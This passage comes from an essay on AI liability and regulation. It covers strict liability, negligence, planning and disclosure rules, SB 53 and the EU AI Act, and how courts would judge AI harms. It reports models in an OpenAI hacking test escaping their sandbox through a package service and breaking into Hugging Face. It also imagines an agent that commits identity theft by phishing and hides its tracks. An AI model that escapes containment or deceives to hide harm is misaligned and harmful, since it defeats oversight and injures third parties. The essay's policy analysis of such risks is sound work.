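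Van der Merwe and colleagues share the worry about optimistic companies, and Weil concedes that it is fair. In 2024 he gave the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not take the risk of extinction seriously. How much this objection weakens the case for liability depends on why developers take risks. Weil imagines a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and an even chance of making $100 billion. That is a good bet for the company but a terrible one for everybody else, and the prospect of damages is meant to correct such mismatches. Filan pointed out on AXRP that many people put the danger from AI development as a whole above 10 per cent. At that level, the company's own staff and owners would have strong reasons to stop. If they carry on, they probably don't believe the figure or expect a rival to carry on regardless, and larger damages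 do little to change either belief.

Weil answers that his insurance requirement would bring in an insurer, who would judge the risk more cautiously. He also thinks people who raise the objection may expect too much of policy. A developer might release a system that seemed safe given everything anyone could have known but turned out to be unsafe. Weil says no policy short of a ban will prevent that, because part of the problem is technical.

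That second answer works for mistakes that everyone shares. If all five developers had put the risk at 0.01 per cent, a regulator would probably have done so too. G's mistake is different, because C, D and E had better estimates at the time. To stop G, a regulator would need a better estimate than G's and the legal power to act on it, but it would not have to know more than the best-informed developer. The British institute might supply the estimate, but it has no power to block a release.

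## Does the argument defeat all regulation, or only detailed rules?

Weil's argument concerns regulators who must specify precautions. But regulators can also require a result, demand a plan, ask for information or refuse permission, and these depend on different kinds of knowledge.

| Form of regulation | What the regulator must know | What the developer must find out | How failure comes to light |
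|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Which steps make a system safe | How to carry out those steps | An inspector sees that the company skipped a step |
| Performance standard | Which results are acceptable and how to measure them | How to reach the result | A failed test or an accident |
| Management-based regulation | What a competent risk analysis looks like | Its own risks and how to control them | An audit of the plan and of whether staff follow it |
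| Disclosure duty | Which questions to ask | The answers | Whistleblowers, or outsiders who spot contradictions |
| Licensing | Whether the evidence for a particular system is good enough | Evidence that will persuade the regulator | Review before release |

The argument is strongest against prescriptive rules. It is much weaker against duties to plan and report, which make up most existing AI law, though those duties have other problems.

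### Rules about steps and rules about results

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accept much of Weil's premise but draw a different conclusion. They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models, a fixed rule that could backfire. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban could stop developers from checking whether it does. They allow for narrow rules where the right step is obvious, such as requiring chatbots to give out a crisis line when a user asks how to harm himself.

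A regulator can set a performance standard without knowing how to meet it, but someone has to measure the result. That is easy enough for an AI-assisted car brake, which can be tested like any other brake. A general-purpose model has so many uses that, according to Coglianese and Crum, the outputs of concern may be too numerous or too hard to define, and outsiders may be unable to monitor them.

Rare disasters are even harder to measure. Suppose a standard allowed each release at most a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if every release carried the same risk, a regulator would need to see about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the industry met the standard. The regulator would therefore have to measure something else, such as how long experts need to get instructions for making a weapon out of a model, and hope that this tracks the real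 danger.

### Making the company plan

Coglianese and Lazer suggest that a performance standard is workable if the government can measure results cheaply, and that a prescriptive rule is workable if companies are alike and their technology is stable. In their view, the case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds.

Frontier AI seems to belong in that last group because its technology changes so quickly that a rule written for this year's models may not fit next year's. Coglianese and Crum stress a different reason, the variety of AI, which ranges from film recommendations to self-driving cars. That reason applies less to frontier developers, who are a handful of companies training broadly similar models.

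Food safety shows how a planning duty works. American meat inspectors traditionally relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each company charts its production process, lists what could go wrong at each stage and identifies the points where it can remove or reduce hazards. It sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it and says what staff will do if a check fails. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples, and find the company in violation if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food.

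Under this approach, every route out of the sandbox in OpenAI's hacking test would have been a control point, including the package service. OpenAI would have had to say what traffic it expected there, watch for anything else and decide when to stop the test. An inspector who didn't know about the flaw in the package service could still have noticed that nobody was monitoring it. The plan would probably not have revealed the flaw, but monitoring might have detected the models as they left the sandbox.

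For AI in general, Coglianese and Crum want companies to document what a system is for, list its possible failures and harms, and attack it to look for weaknesses. Regulators could demand to see this work and information about training, a power the British institute lacks. Outside auditors might also review the plan. Coglianese and Crum suggest that such a review might have prompted more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona road in 2018.

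### What planning rules have achieved

The largest body of evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals. Since 1989 Massachusetts has required plants that use large amounts of these chemicals to study how they use them, write a plan to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. The plants do not have to follow their plans or meet any target (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind.

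Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those in the fourteen states that had planning laws with those elsewhere. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the research project behind her study, says that plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by 30 per cent more than the others. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, which covers nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, puts the reduction from state prevention programmes at 11 to 15 per cent.

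Both estimates rely on what the plants themselves reported, and a plant can stop reporting a chemical once it uses less than a threshold amount. Stavins and Miller imagine a plant that reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals one year and 495 pounds of only the first the next. Its reported releases have fallen by about half, but if it still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, its true releases have fallen by only half of one per cent. They estimate that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could come from plants no longer reporting chemicals they still release. Plants in other states had reporting thresholds too, so Bennear's comparison could be off by much less, but I trust the direction of her result more than its size.

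The juice rule provides better evidence because its effect was measured in illnesses rather than companies' own reports. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used national illness data from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in juice-related illness with the change in a comparison group. They estimate that the rule prevents 462 to 508 illnesses a year, and find that its benefits compare well with its costs. However, the rule also sets a performance standard, requiring processors to cut the most worrying microbe 100,000-fold, so planning may not explain the whole reduction in illness.

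Older kinds of rule have also had disappointing results. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* examines federal air-pollution standards that regulators based on available technology, and finds little or no extra reduction in toxic emissions from oil refining, drug manufacturing and wood furniture making.

It is hard to know how far this carries over to AI. A factory that studies its chemical use may discover that it is wasting money and cut back without further pressure. Some AI precautions may also save money, but delaying a profitable release does not. Planning's effects are also easier to measure for pollution and food poisoning, which are common enough to count, than for AI catastrophes, because nobody can count the ones a plan prevented. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, warned that results were unlikely to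 be reliable enough to make planning the mainstay of environmental protection. Twenty years later, Coglianese and Crum write that planning may often be "the only practical option" for AI harms that are hard to specify. Both judgments could be right, since the alternatives may be worse for AI than they were for pollution.

### Asking for information or permission

Disclosure rules require the least knowledge from regulators, and sometimes they are enough to change how companies behave. Coglianese and Nash report that when American companies first had to publish their toxic releases, some managers were shocked to find their companies near the top of the list of polluters and began setting goals and monitoring progress. But Stavins and Miller found no evidence that chlorine plants subject to the same requirement were more likely to adopt cleaner technology. Disclosure gives a company little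 reason to change if it already knows its risks and can tolerate the publicity.

Licensing can put the burden of proof on the developer. A driving examiner can fail a learner without knowing how to teach driving, and a regulator could refuse a model without knowing how to fix it. That would give the regulator legal power to stop an overoptimistic developer like G. But the examiner knows what good driving looks like, while there is no agreed test for whether a highly capable model is safe. Without one, a regulator might refuse every model, which amounts to the ban Weil describes, or approve any application that came with enough documents.

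Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, observes that lawmakers have mostly chosen the light-touch end of the range from licensing to self-regulation. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) likewise describes nearly all Western AI regulation as management-based.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, combines planning with disclosure. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties. No official has to approve the framework, but the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). This goes further than Massachusetts, where a plant may ignore its plan.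 Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent harm, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

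The European Union gives its regulator a larger role. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter write a risk framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They usually also have to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

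None of these laws requires an official to know how to build a safe model. They do require lawmakers to decide whom to cover, and lawmakers can get that wrong. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the EU presumes a model is highly capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds of this kind would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would regulate the company instead of the model. Ball doubts that a central regulator can keep up with AI, but he notes that so few companies work at the frontier that observing them would not require a huge increase in government capacity.

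### Paperwork and the risk that remains

A defender of liability can answer that if officials can't tell which precautions work, they may not be able to tell whether a company's safety plan is good either. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that companies may "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that critical safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance, because the system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge.

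Judging a plan is still easier than writing one. An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised, and can ask why one developer monitors something that its competitors ignore. These checks will not reveal a mistake that every developer makes, but they should catch some empty plans.

The objection about price is harder to answer. Suppose a developer follows its plan perfectly and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident to 1 per cent, which leaves $10 million of expected harm. Another precaution would cost $3 million and halve the remaining risk, cutting expected harm by $5 million. The developer has already met its planning duty, so that duty gives it no reason to take the precaution. Full strict liability does, but only if the developer expects to pay in at least 60 per cent of the cases where it causes harm.

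SB 53 may even reward developers for promising less. A developer risks a penalty if it commits to an expensive safeguard and then skips it, but not if it never mentioned the safeguard. Publishing the frameworks is meant to counteract this by letting outsiders compare them, but that works only if customers, investors or voters care about the differences.

### What courts do not see

Regulators can act on a danger before anyone has a legal claim. After the GitHub incident, for example, an agency with the right powers could have demanded the logs and ordered changes. Kaminski adds that lawsuits are difficult when harm is spread across many people or is still only a risk, as is often the case with AI. California also now requires developers to give it summaries of their internal risk assessments, which courts would not normally see.

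Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, want lawmakers to concentrate on reporting duties before expanding liability. They expect greater liability to leave much of the choice of safeguards to insurers, who lack the data to choose well, just as they lacked data on cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties in deciding which safeguards to require, but argue that mandatory reports would at least build a record of what goes wrong and which precautions help.

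This is a good argument for reporting but a weaker one for holding back on liability, since a legislature can require companies both to report accidents and to pay for them. The best reason to put reporting first is that fear of lawsuits discourages candour. Schwarcz and Wolff describe companies that kept cyberattacks quiet partly for that reason, and lawyers who preferred not to have the details written down.

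SB 53 will probably supply less of this information than they hope. Before passing it, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Legislature. This excludes many of the near misses that would be most useful for preventing a disaster. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. Outsiders will therefore mostly have to rely on anonymised annual summaries, which the state must begin publishing by January 2027 and which could omit the Hugging Face break-in.

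## Which liability rule makes developers look for new safety measures?

Accident reports can help officials see which known precautions work, but someone still has to invent new ones. Strict liability gives developers a financial reason to look for them, while negligence mostly does not, because of how courts decide whether a defendant was careless.

### The missing bargee

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as an algebraic formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted the ropes. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The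 court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce what the owner could collect from the tug companies.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

*B < PL*

A storm or a crowded harbour raises the probability of an accident (*P*). Keeping a man aboard day and night raises the burden of taking precautions (*B*), and Hand did not want the barge to become "the bargee's prison". He held only that, in such a busy harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

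When a precaution removes only part of a risk, the sensible comparison is between its cost and the expected harm it prevents. If Developer A could prevent $10 million of expected harm by spending $4 million, it would be negligent not to. Negligence and strict liability therefore both push A to take such a precaution, provided that everyone knows it exists.

### Tugs without radios

A company can't always defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also by Hand, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings by radio, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the forecast. The two tugs missed it because their radios, which belonged to the masters, were not working.

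Only one line of coastal tugs supplied its vessels with radios, so the owner could fairly say that most of the industry did without them. Hand held the owner liable anyway. A good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". One of the masters testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast, which made it easy to link the missing radio to the loss.

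Negligence law works well for spreading a precaution that already exists. If one AI developer monitored all the traffic leaving its test machines at low cost, a jury could find its competitors negligent for not doing the same, even if most of them didn't. But the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* was liable for not buying radios that were already available, and no court would have held it liable for failing to invent them.

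*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets a similar limit. A reasonable developer has to know the commonly used techniques and cannot excuse itself by pointing to poor practice across its industry, but the law would not expect it to use research that is not yet well established in practice. Choi suggests that AI might be better suited to "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, because methods are changing fast and experts disagree about them. A developer that followed one recognised school of practice would then usually avoid liability. That would leave room for experiment, but courts would lose much of the power, recognised in *The T.J. Hooper*, to find a whole industry's practice negligent.

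### Naming the precaution

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to say what the defendant should have done differently. Weil wrote in 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5, that if the company did all the standard tests on the model and somebody then got around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He compares this with an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip at all.

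*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) describes a harder case. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. To win against the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which they can't do if nobody knows how to stop an agent from behaving this way.

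The victims might argue instead that the developer should have done more research. The Hand formula allows that argument in principle, but proving it is very hard.

### A search worth $1 million

Suppose A has now taken the known precaution and still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. It could spend $1 million searching for a new safety measure, with a 50 per cent chance of finding one. The measure would cost another $1 million to install and would halve the remaining risk.

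If A has to pay for the harm, finding the measure would save it $4 million, because it could spend $1 million to prevent $5 million of expected harm. An even chance of saving $4 million is worth $2 million, so after subtracting the $1 million cost of the search, A has an expected gain of $1 million.

| Liability rule | A's expected cost without the search | A's expected cost with the search |
|---|---|---|
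| Strict liability | $10m, all damages | $9m: $7.5m in damages and $1.5m on safety |
| Negligence | Nothing | $1.5m, all on safety |

Under strict liability, A searches for new safety measures. Under negligence, A owes no damages whether or not it searches, because it has already taken every precaution a court could name. It therefore does not search, and the public continues to bear the $10 million. Finding a new measure would even cost A money, because once A knows of a $1 million measure that prevents $5 million of expected harm, leaving it out is negligent under Hand's formula.

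A court that knew these numbers could find the developer negligent for not searching, because $1.5 million of average spending would have prevented $2.5 million of expected harm. A real court would have to estimate how likely the research was to succeed when nobody had done it. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, doubt that courts can judge how much safety research a manufacturer should have done, and would leave that decision to the manufacturer.

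The plaintiff also has to prove causation, by showing that the search would more likely than not have prevented her injury. The search had only a 50 per cent chance of finding the measure, and the measure would have stopped only half of all accidents, so the chance that the search would have prevented her injury is 25 per cent. With a known measure, she could examine how the accident happened and show that it was the kind the measure prevents, but she cannot do this for a measure that was never found.

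Strict liability gives developers an incentive to search for new safety measures, but that incentive is easily lost. A's search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 25 per cent. At even odds, A must also expect to pay for at least 60 per cent of the harm it does. If A already had the measure, it would install it as long as it expected to pay for 20 per cent. Anything that makes lawsuits less likely to succeed can therefore stop developers from searching for new measures even when they would still use the ones they have.

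Choi objects that strict liability draws out useful knowledge only if developers have it. If they "do not actually know" how to avoid harm at reasonable cost, he writes, strict liability is merely a deterrent penalty. He prefers negligence partly because courts then examine what engineers did, whereas rules about the product let engineers dissociate themselves from the damage. His objection holds when research is unlikely to solve the problem, but it is weaker when a developer has a fair chance of finding an answer it doesn't yet have, as A does. Even when research is hopeless, the penalty may be useful because it can lead a developer to do less of an activity it can't make safer.

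### Doing less of it

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two rules lead to different amounts of risky activity. Under negligence, a careful driver does not pay for the accidents he still causes, so he considers only his own benefit when deciding how much to drive. Under strict liability, he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay. Strict liability also raises taxi fares to cover the expected damages, so people take fewer rides.

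A frontier developer's level of activity includes how many models it releases, how widely it deploys them and whether it releases a particular model. If a release would earn A $6 million but carry $10 million of expected harm even after A took every known precaution, A would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. A court applying negligence would be unlikely to ask whether A should have released the model, just as it would not ask whether the SUV driver should have stayed at home.

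The choice of rule matters less when the victims are well-informed customers. In Shavell's example, diners who know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning weigh it along with the price of a meal, so careless restaurants lose business. Weil applies the same distinction to AI. Users can punish the developer of a dangerous product by switching to a competitor, at least when they can detect the harm, but outsiders can't. Hugging Face could not have protected itself from OpenAI's test by switching to another developer's products.

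Victims can sometimes prevent harm too. A hospital that leaves its network unpatched makes an AI-assisted attack more likely to succeed, and full compensation would reduce its reason to fix the problem. The usual remedy is a contributory negligence defence, which bars or reduces recovery for careless victims. Under strict liability with this defence, pedestrians cross the road carefully but still walk too much. Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm can get both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. This problem seems fairly minor for AI, where developers' decisions about what to release probably affect the risk much more than any activity their victims could give up.

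### How a court might get there

Judges could apply strict liability to frontier AI without new legislation by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil wants them to do this for the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands. The developer would then pay for any foreseeable harm from the activity's inherent danger. Weil argues that reasonable care leaves a large risk because nobody knows how to make these systems safe, which is also his premise for opposing detailed rules. A developer could therefore weaken this argument by showing that safety research had succeeded.

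Courts have limited strict liability to a narrow category of activities. In January 1979, a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a highly toxic chemical, at a rail yard in the Chicago suburbs. American Cyanamid had made the chemical, leased the car and filled it (Sykes 2007, *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*). The state ordered the railway company that ran the yard to take decontamination measures. In 1990, a federal appeals court held that sending such a chemical through a populated area did not make the shipper strictly liable (ELR's summary of *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co.*).

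Lawyers for a frontier developer would surely cite that decision. Weil could answer that engineers know how to keep a tank car from leaking, but not how to make a highly capable AI model reliable. The requirement that the activity be uncommon could also be an obstacle. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but using one is now common, so a court might accept the argument for training but not for deployment.

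Choi points out that most of product liability now depends on reasonableness, even though it sounds like a route to strict liability. A design defect affects every copy of a product, as a flaw in a model's training would. To prove one, a plaintiff in many American courts must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The victims of the phishing agent would therefore be in roughly the same position as under negligence, because they would have to show the court a safer model that nobody knows how to build.

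A manufacturing defect is different because the product departs from its intended design, as a single badly made soda bottle does. The plaintiff therefore need not propose a better design. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help some plaintiffs, but they would still have to show what adequate data looks like, and bad data does not explain every failure. Page, writing about products in general, proposed a more direct solution. He would hold manufacturers strictly liable at least for design risks unknown at the time of sale, which he saw as a "modest incentive" to improve safety.

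### Leaving the manufacturer with the rest

Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose a rule called manufacturer residual liability, which holds the people around a robot liable for their negligence and makes the manufacturer strictly liable when none of them was negligent. If a surgeon uses a surgical robot on the wrong patient or ignores its alerts, the surgeon pays. If neither the surgeon nor the patient was negligent and the robot cut out healthy tissue that it misidentified as a tumour, the manufacturer pays, whether or not anyone can identify a defect.

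Guerra and colleagues divide liability this way because a court can find out whether a surgeon ignored an alert but not whether the manufacturer did enough research. Bearing the losses that remain after everyone has taken the required care gives a party a reason to take precautions that courts cannot see, and Guerra and colleagues think the manufacturer's hidden precautions matter most.

Their model can be simplified by holding fixed how much people use the robots and how carefully they behave. Let *r* be the manufacturer's spending on research and *k/r* the expected harm, where *k* is larger if people use the robots more or if accidents do more damage. The total cost is

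*r + k/r*

and it is lowest when *r* equals the square root of *k*. If *k* is 100 and the amounts are in millions of dollars, the best choice is to spend $10 million on research, which leaves $10 million of expected harm. Spending $5 million or $20 million would bring the total to $25 million. Under residual liability the manufacturer pays both terms and chooses $10 million. Under ordinary negligence, when everybody is careful, the victims bear *k/r*, and the manufacturer has no reason of this kind to spend on research.

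Research is also what economists call a durable precaution, because an improved algorithm stays safer, whereas a driver has to pay attention on every trip. A manufacturer with safer robots therefore pays less in damages on each use and can charge less, so the market can favour safety even if buyers cannot judge it.

One drawback is that careful operators never pay for accidents, so they use the robots too much. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to meter the robots and charge a per-use fee that covers the expected harm. AI companies that already charge by usage could do this fairly easily, but a developer cannot do it once it has published its model for anyone to download.

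The model fits frontier AI less well in other respects. It assumes that each extra dollar of research makes the product safer, whereas alignment research might cost a great deal and find nothing. It also handles criminal misuse poorly. A user who tricks an AI system into helping with a cyberattack is plainly at fault, so under the rule the user pays and the developer owes nothing. Since such users can rarely afford the damages, the developer would have little reason to look for better safeguards against misuse, which are among the precautions governments most want. An older proposal by Hay and Spier, which Guerra and colleagues distinguish from their own, would make the manufacturer pay when the user cannot. Combining the two would give developers much of the missing incentive.

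As AI agents need less supervision, there will be fewer careless operators to blame, and the rule will become ordinary strict liability with a defence when the victim was careless. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried their rule in practice.

### Benefits that go to other people

Strict liability can make a developer drop a project that would benefit society. A model might bring $30 million of benefits and $10 million of expected harm, while the developer can charge its customers for only $8 million of the benefits. Going ahead would leave society $20 million better off, but the developer would lose $2 million.

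Herbosch gives the example of a partly self-driving car that reduces accidents. Much of the benefit goes to cyclists and other drivers, who pay the manufacturer nothing. Even a crash can help future passengers if engineers learn from it. Herbosch considers reducing developers' liability to reflect these benefits, but notes that this moves some of the loss to victims, such as a patient who doesn't know that an AI tool read her scan and so can't do anything about it. He suggests combining strict liability with subsidies or insurance schemes that spread the cost across society.

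Weil also prefers subsidies to excusing developers from damages. In the example, a $3 million grant would let the project go ahead and keep the developer's full incentive to reduce the $10 million of expected harm. Excusing the developer would let the project go ahead too, but it would remove that incentive and give the most help to the developers that do the most damage, regardless of how much good they do.

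Subsidies bring back part of the knowledge problem, since officials have to guess which projects will benefit outsiders. Wrong guesses are more tolerable here than in safety regulation, because a bad grant wastes money, while a mistaken safety rule may leave a danger in place. All of this matters only to the extent that innovation responds to liability, which economists have tried to measure in other industries.

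### Writing down the danger

Under negligence, an engineer's memo about a danger may help a future plaintiff, because it is evidence that the company could foresee the harm. If the memo proposes a fix that the company doesn't adopt, it also identifies a precaution the company failed to take. A competitor that never investigated the danger has no such memo for a plaintiff to use.

A company gains little from skipping the tests that everyone else runs, because a jury can find the omission itself careless. But negligence does discourage investigation beyond the standard tests, which is the kind most likely to turn up something new. For example, it discourages A's search, because finding the measure would oblige A to install it.

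Lawmakers could respond by treating thorough documentation as evidence of care, though companies may then produce many useless documents to earn credit. Or they could drop the fault test. Under strict liability, A owes the same damages whether or not the memo exists, so it has less to fear from investigating. Guerra and colleagues even expect their rule to lead manufacturers to install black boxes and decision logs, because a manufacturer doesn't have to pay if it can prove the operator was careless. Those logs would help courts a lot, but they mainly record how people used the robot and wouldn't necessarily show what the manufacturer knew about the robot's dangers.

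The punitive damages that Weil wants for catastrophes that could have happened would bring back some of developers' fear of recording risks, because a developer's own estimate might be the best evidence of the risk. If an internal memo put the chance of disaster at 0.2 per cent, the developer could owe much more in damages. Strict liability for ordinary damages makes honest records safer to keep, but under Weil's full proposal lawmakers would probably still need to require those records, as California has begun to do.

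### Research that helps rivals

Even under strict liability, A ignores the value of its research to competitors. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, calls this a public good problem. One company can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, and it is hard to use an idea for long without others learning it.

If five developers were all in A's position and could all use the new measure, finding it would be worth $4 million to each of them, or $20 million in total. An even chance of finding it would be worth $10 million to the group, but A would count only its own $2 million. A would still pay for the search if it cost $1 million, but not if it cost $3 million, even though the group's expected net gain would then be $7 million.

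Strict liability can reward a company for finding a safety measure and also for not sharing it. A might try to keep its measure secret, since it would then pay less in damages than its rivals and could perhaps undercut their prices. That prospect makes the search more attractive to A, but secrecy leaves the other four models as dangerous as before.

Private donors already pay for some of this work, as Weil notes, and governments could fund more of it. Weil favours prizes, which suit the problem because officials can offer them without knowing the solution in advance, as long as they can recognise it. For example, it would be easier to judge who had found flaws that the organisers planted in a model than to judge who had made AI safe.

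### When being first is worth more

Competition can also make a search more expensive, because searching delays release. If being first to release a new type of model were worth $100 million to A, and the search lowered its chance of being first by five percentage points, the delay would cost A an expected $5 million. That is more than the $1 million A would otherwise gain from searching, so it would not search, even under perfect strict liability.

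Making a developer's rivals strictly liable too would not remove the problem. If all the developers paused to search for safety measures, none would lose its place, but each would do better by continuing while the others paused. Weil accepts that liability does not fully deal with such races. He suggests antitrust exemptions, which could let competitors slow down together. He also suggests international agreements, because a developer might otherwise move to a country with weaker liability.

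Larger damages could change A's decision. If the possible harm were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the search would be worth $23.5 million to A before counting the delay, more than enough to outweigh the $5 million. But A would have to believe that a court would make it pay $10 billion, and have the money to do so.

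## Can courts handle claims against AI developers?

The threat of damages works only if developers expect courts to award them, but judges and jurors have no special knowledge of AI. If an agency with specialist staff cannot tell whether a sandbox is safe, a jury seems unlikely to do better. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that judges and juries may lack the expertise to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, or even whether an injury came from an AI system, and they give this as one reason not to rely on tort law alone.

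Defenders of liability can reply that a court considers a single accident after it has happened and hears experts from both sides. They can add that under strict liability the court does not have to define safe practice at all.

### Judging after the accident

An agency that writes a rule for sandboxes has to anticipate every way a model might escape. A jury in a case about the Hugging Face break-in would already know that OpenAI's models got out through the package service, so it would only have to decide whether OpenAI should have secured or monitored that route.

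But knowing the outcome can also mislead jurors, because people tend to think past events were more predictable than they were, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Suppose a developer skipped a $2 million precaution that would have removed a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million accident. The precaution would have prevented an expected loss of only $1 million, so skipping it was not negligent under Hand's formula. If the accident then happens, jurors may think the chance was more like 5 per cent. That would raise the expected loss to $5 million, and they would find the developer negligent.

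A developer that expects hindsight bias to affect verdicts will expect to pay for some accidents that were not worth preventing, which moves negligence partway towards strict liability. Supporters of strict liability may not mind this much. However, the plaintiff still has to name a precaution, so the bias mainly encourages developers to adopt the safeguards that jurors will ask about. The bias could also help developers in the near-miss cases that Weil wants courts to punish, because jurors who know that no catastrophe followed may find it hard to believe that one was ever likely.

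The best correction is evidence of what the developer knew beforehand, such as staff warnings or reports of earlier incidents. Most of that evidence is in the developer's own files.

### Experts for both sides

To help jurors decide what a competent engineer would have done, each side can call experts and cross-examine the other side's, and courts can look at industry standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that both sources may be unreliable for frontier AI, because many of the leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. A researcher who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to testify against it. Engineers at rival developers may know what OpenAI could have done differently, but their own employers would have to meet any standard they persuaded a court to adopt.

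Getting expertise is probably a bigger problem for families than for states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters that he is "beefing up" his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. An injured person's lawyers have to find and pay for experts case by case.

Existing safety statutes can make the jury's job easier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays a breakdown of eight suits against OpenAI, four of which include claims of "negligence per se", the argument that a defendant was negligent because it broke a safety statute. Jurors can decide whether a developer broke a statute without knowing what a careful AI developer does, but only if a legislature has already written a suitable one.

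The expertise a court needs also depends on the kind of harm. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. Ordinary people can sensibly judge such a claim, or whether a chatbot should keep discussing suicide with a 16-year-old. They would find it much harder to judge whether a training method made a model likely to attack other companies' computers. Juries may be least reliable on the dangers that worry Weil most.

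Strict liability would remove the question of reasonable care, but jurors would still have to decide whether the AI system caused the harm and how much to award. Those questions may be easy when a model has damaged a server, but causation may be the hardest question in the case when a user has died by suicide.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a negligence case

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company that asked its model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escaped through a flaw in the company's containment and damaged millions of machines. They thought the company might be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. OpenAI's test in July 2026 went wrong in a similar way, though with far less damage.

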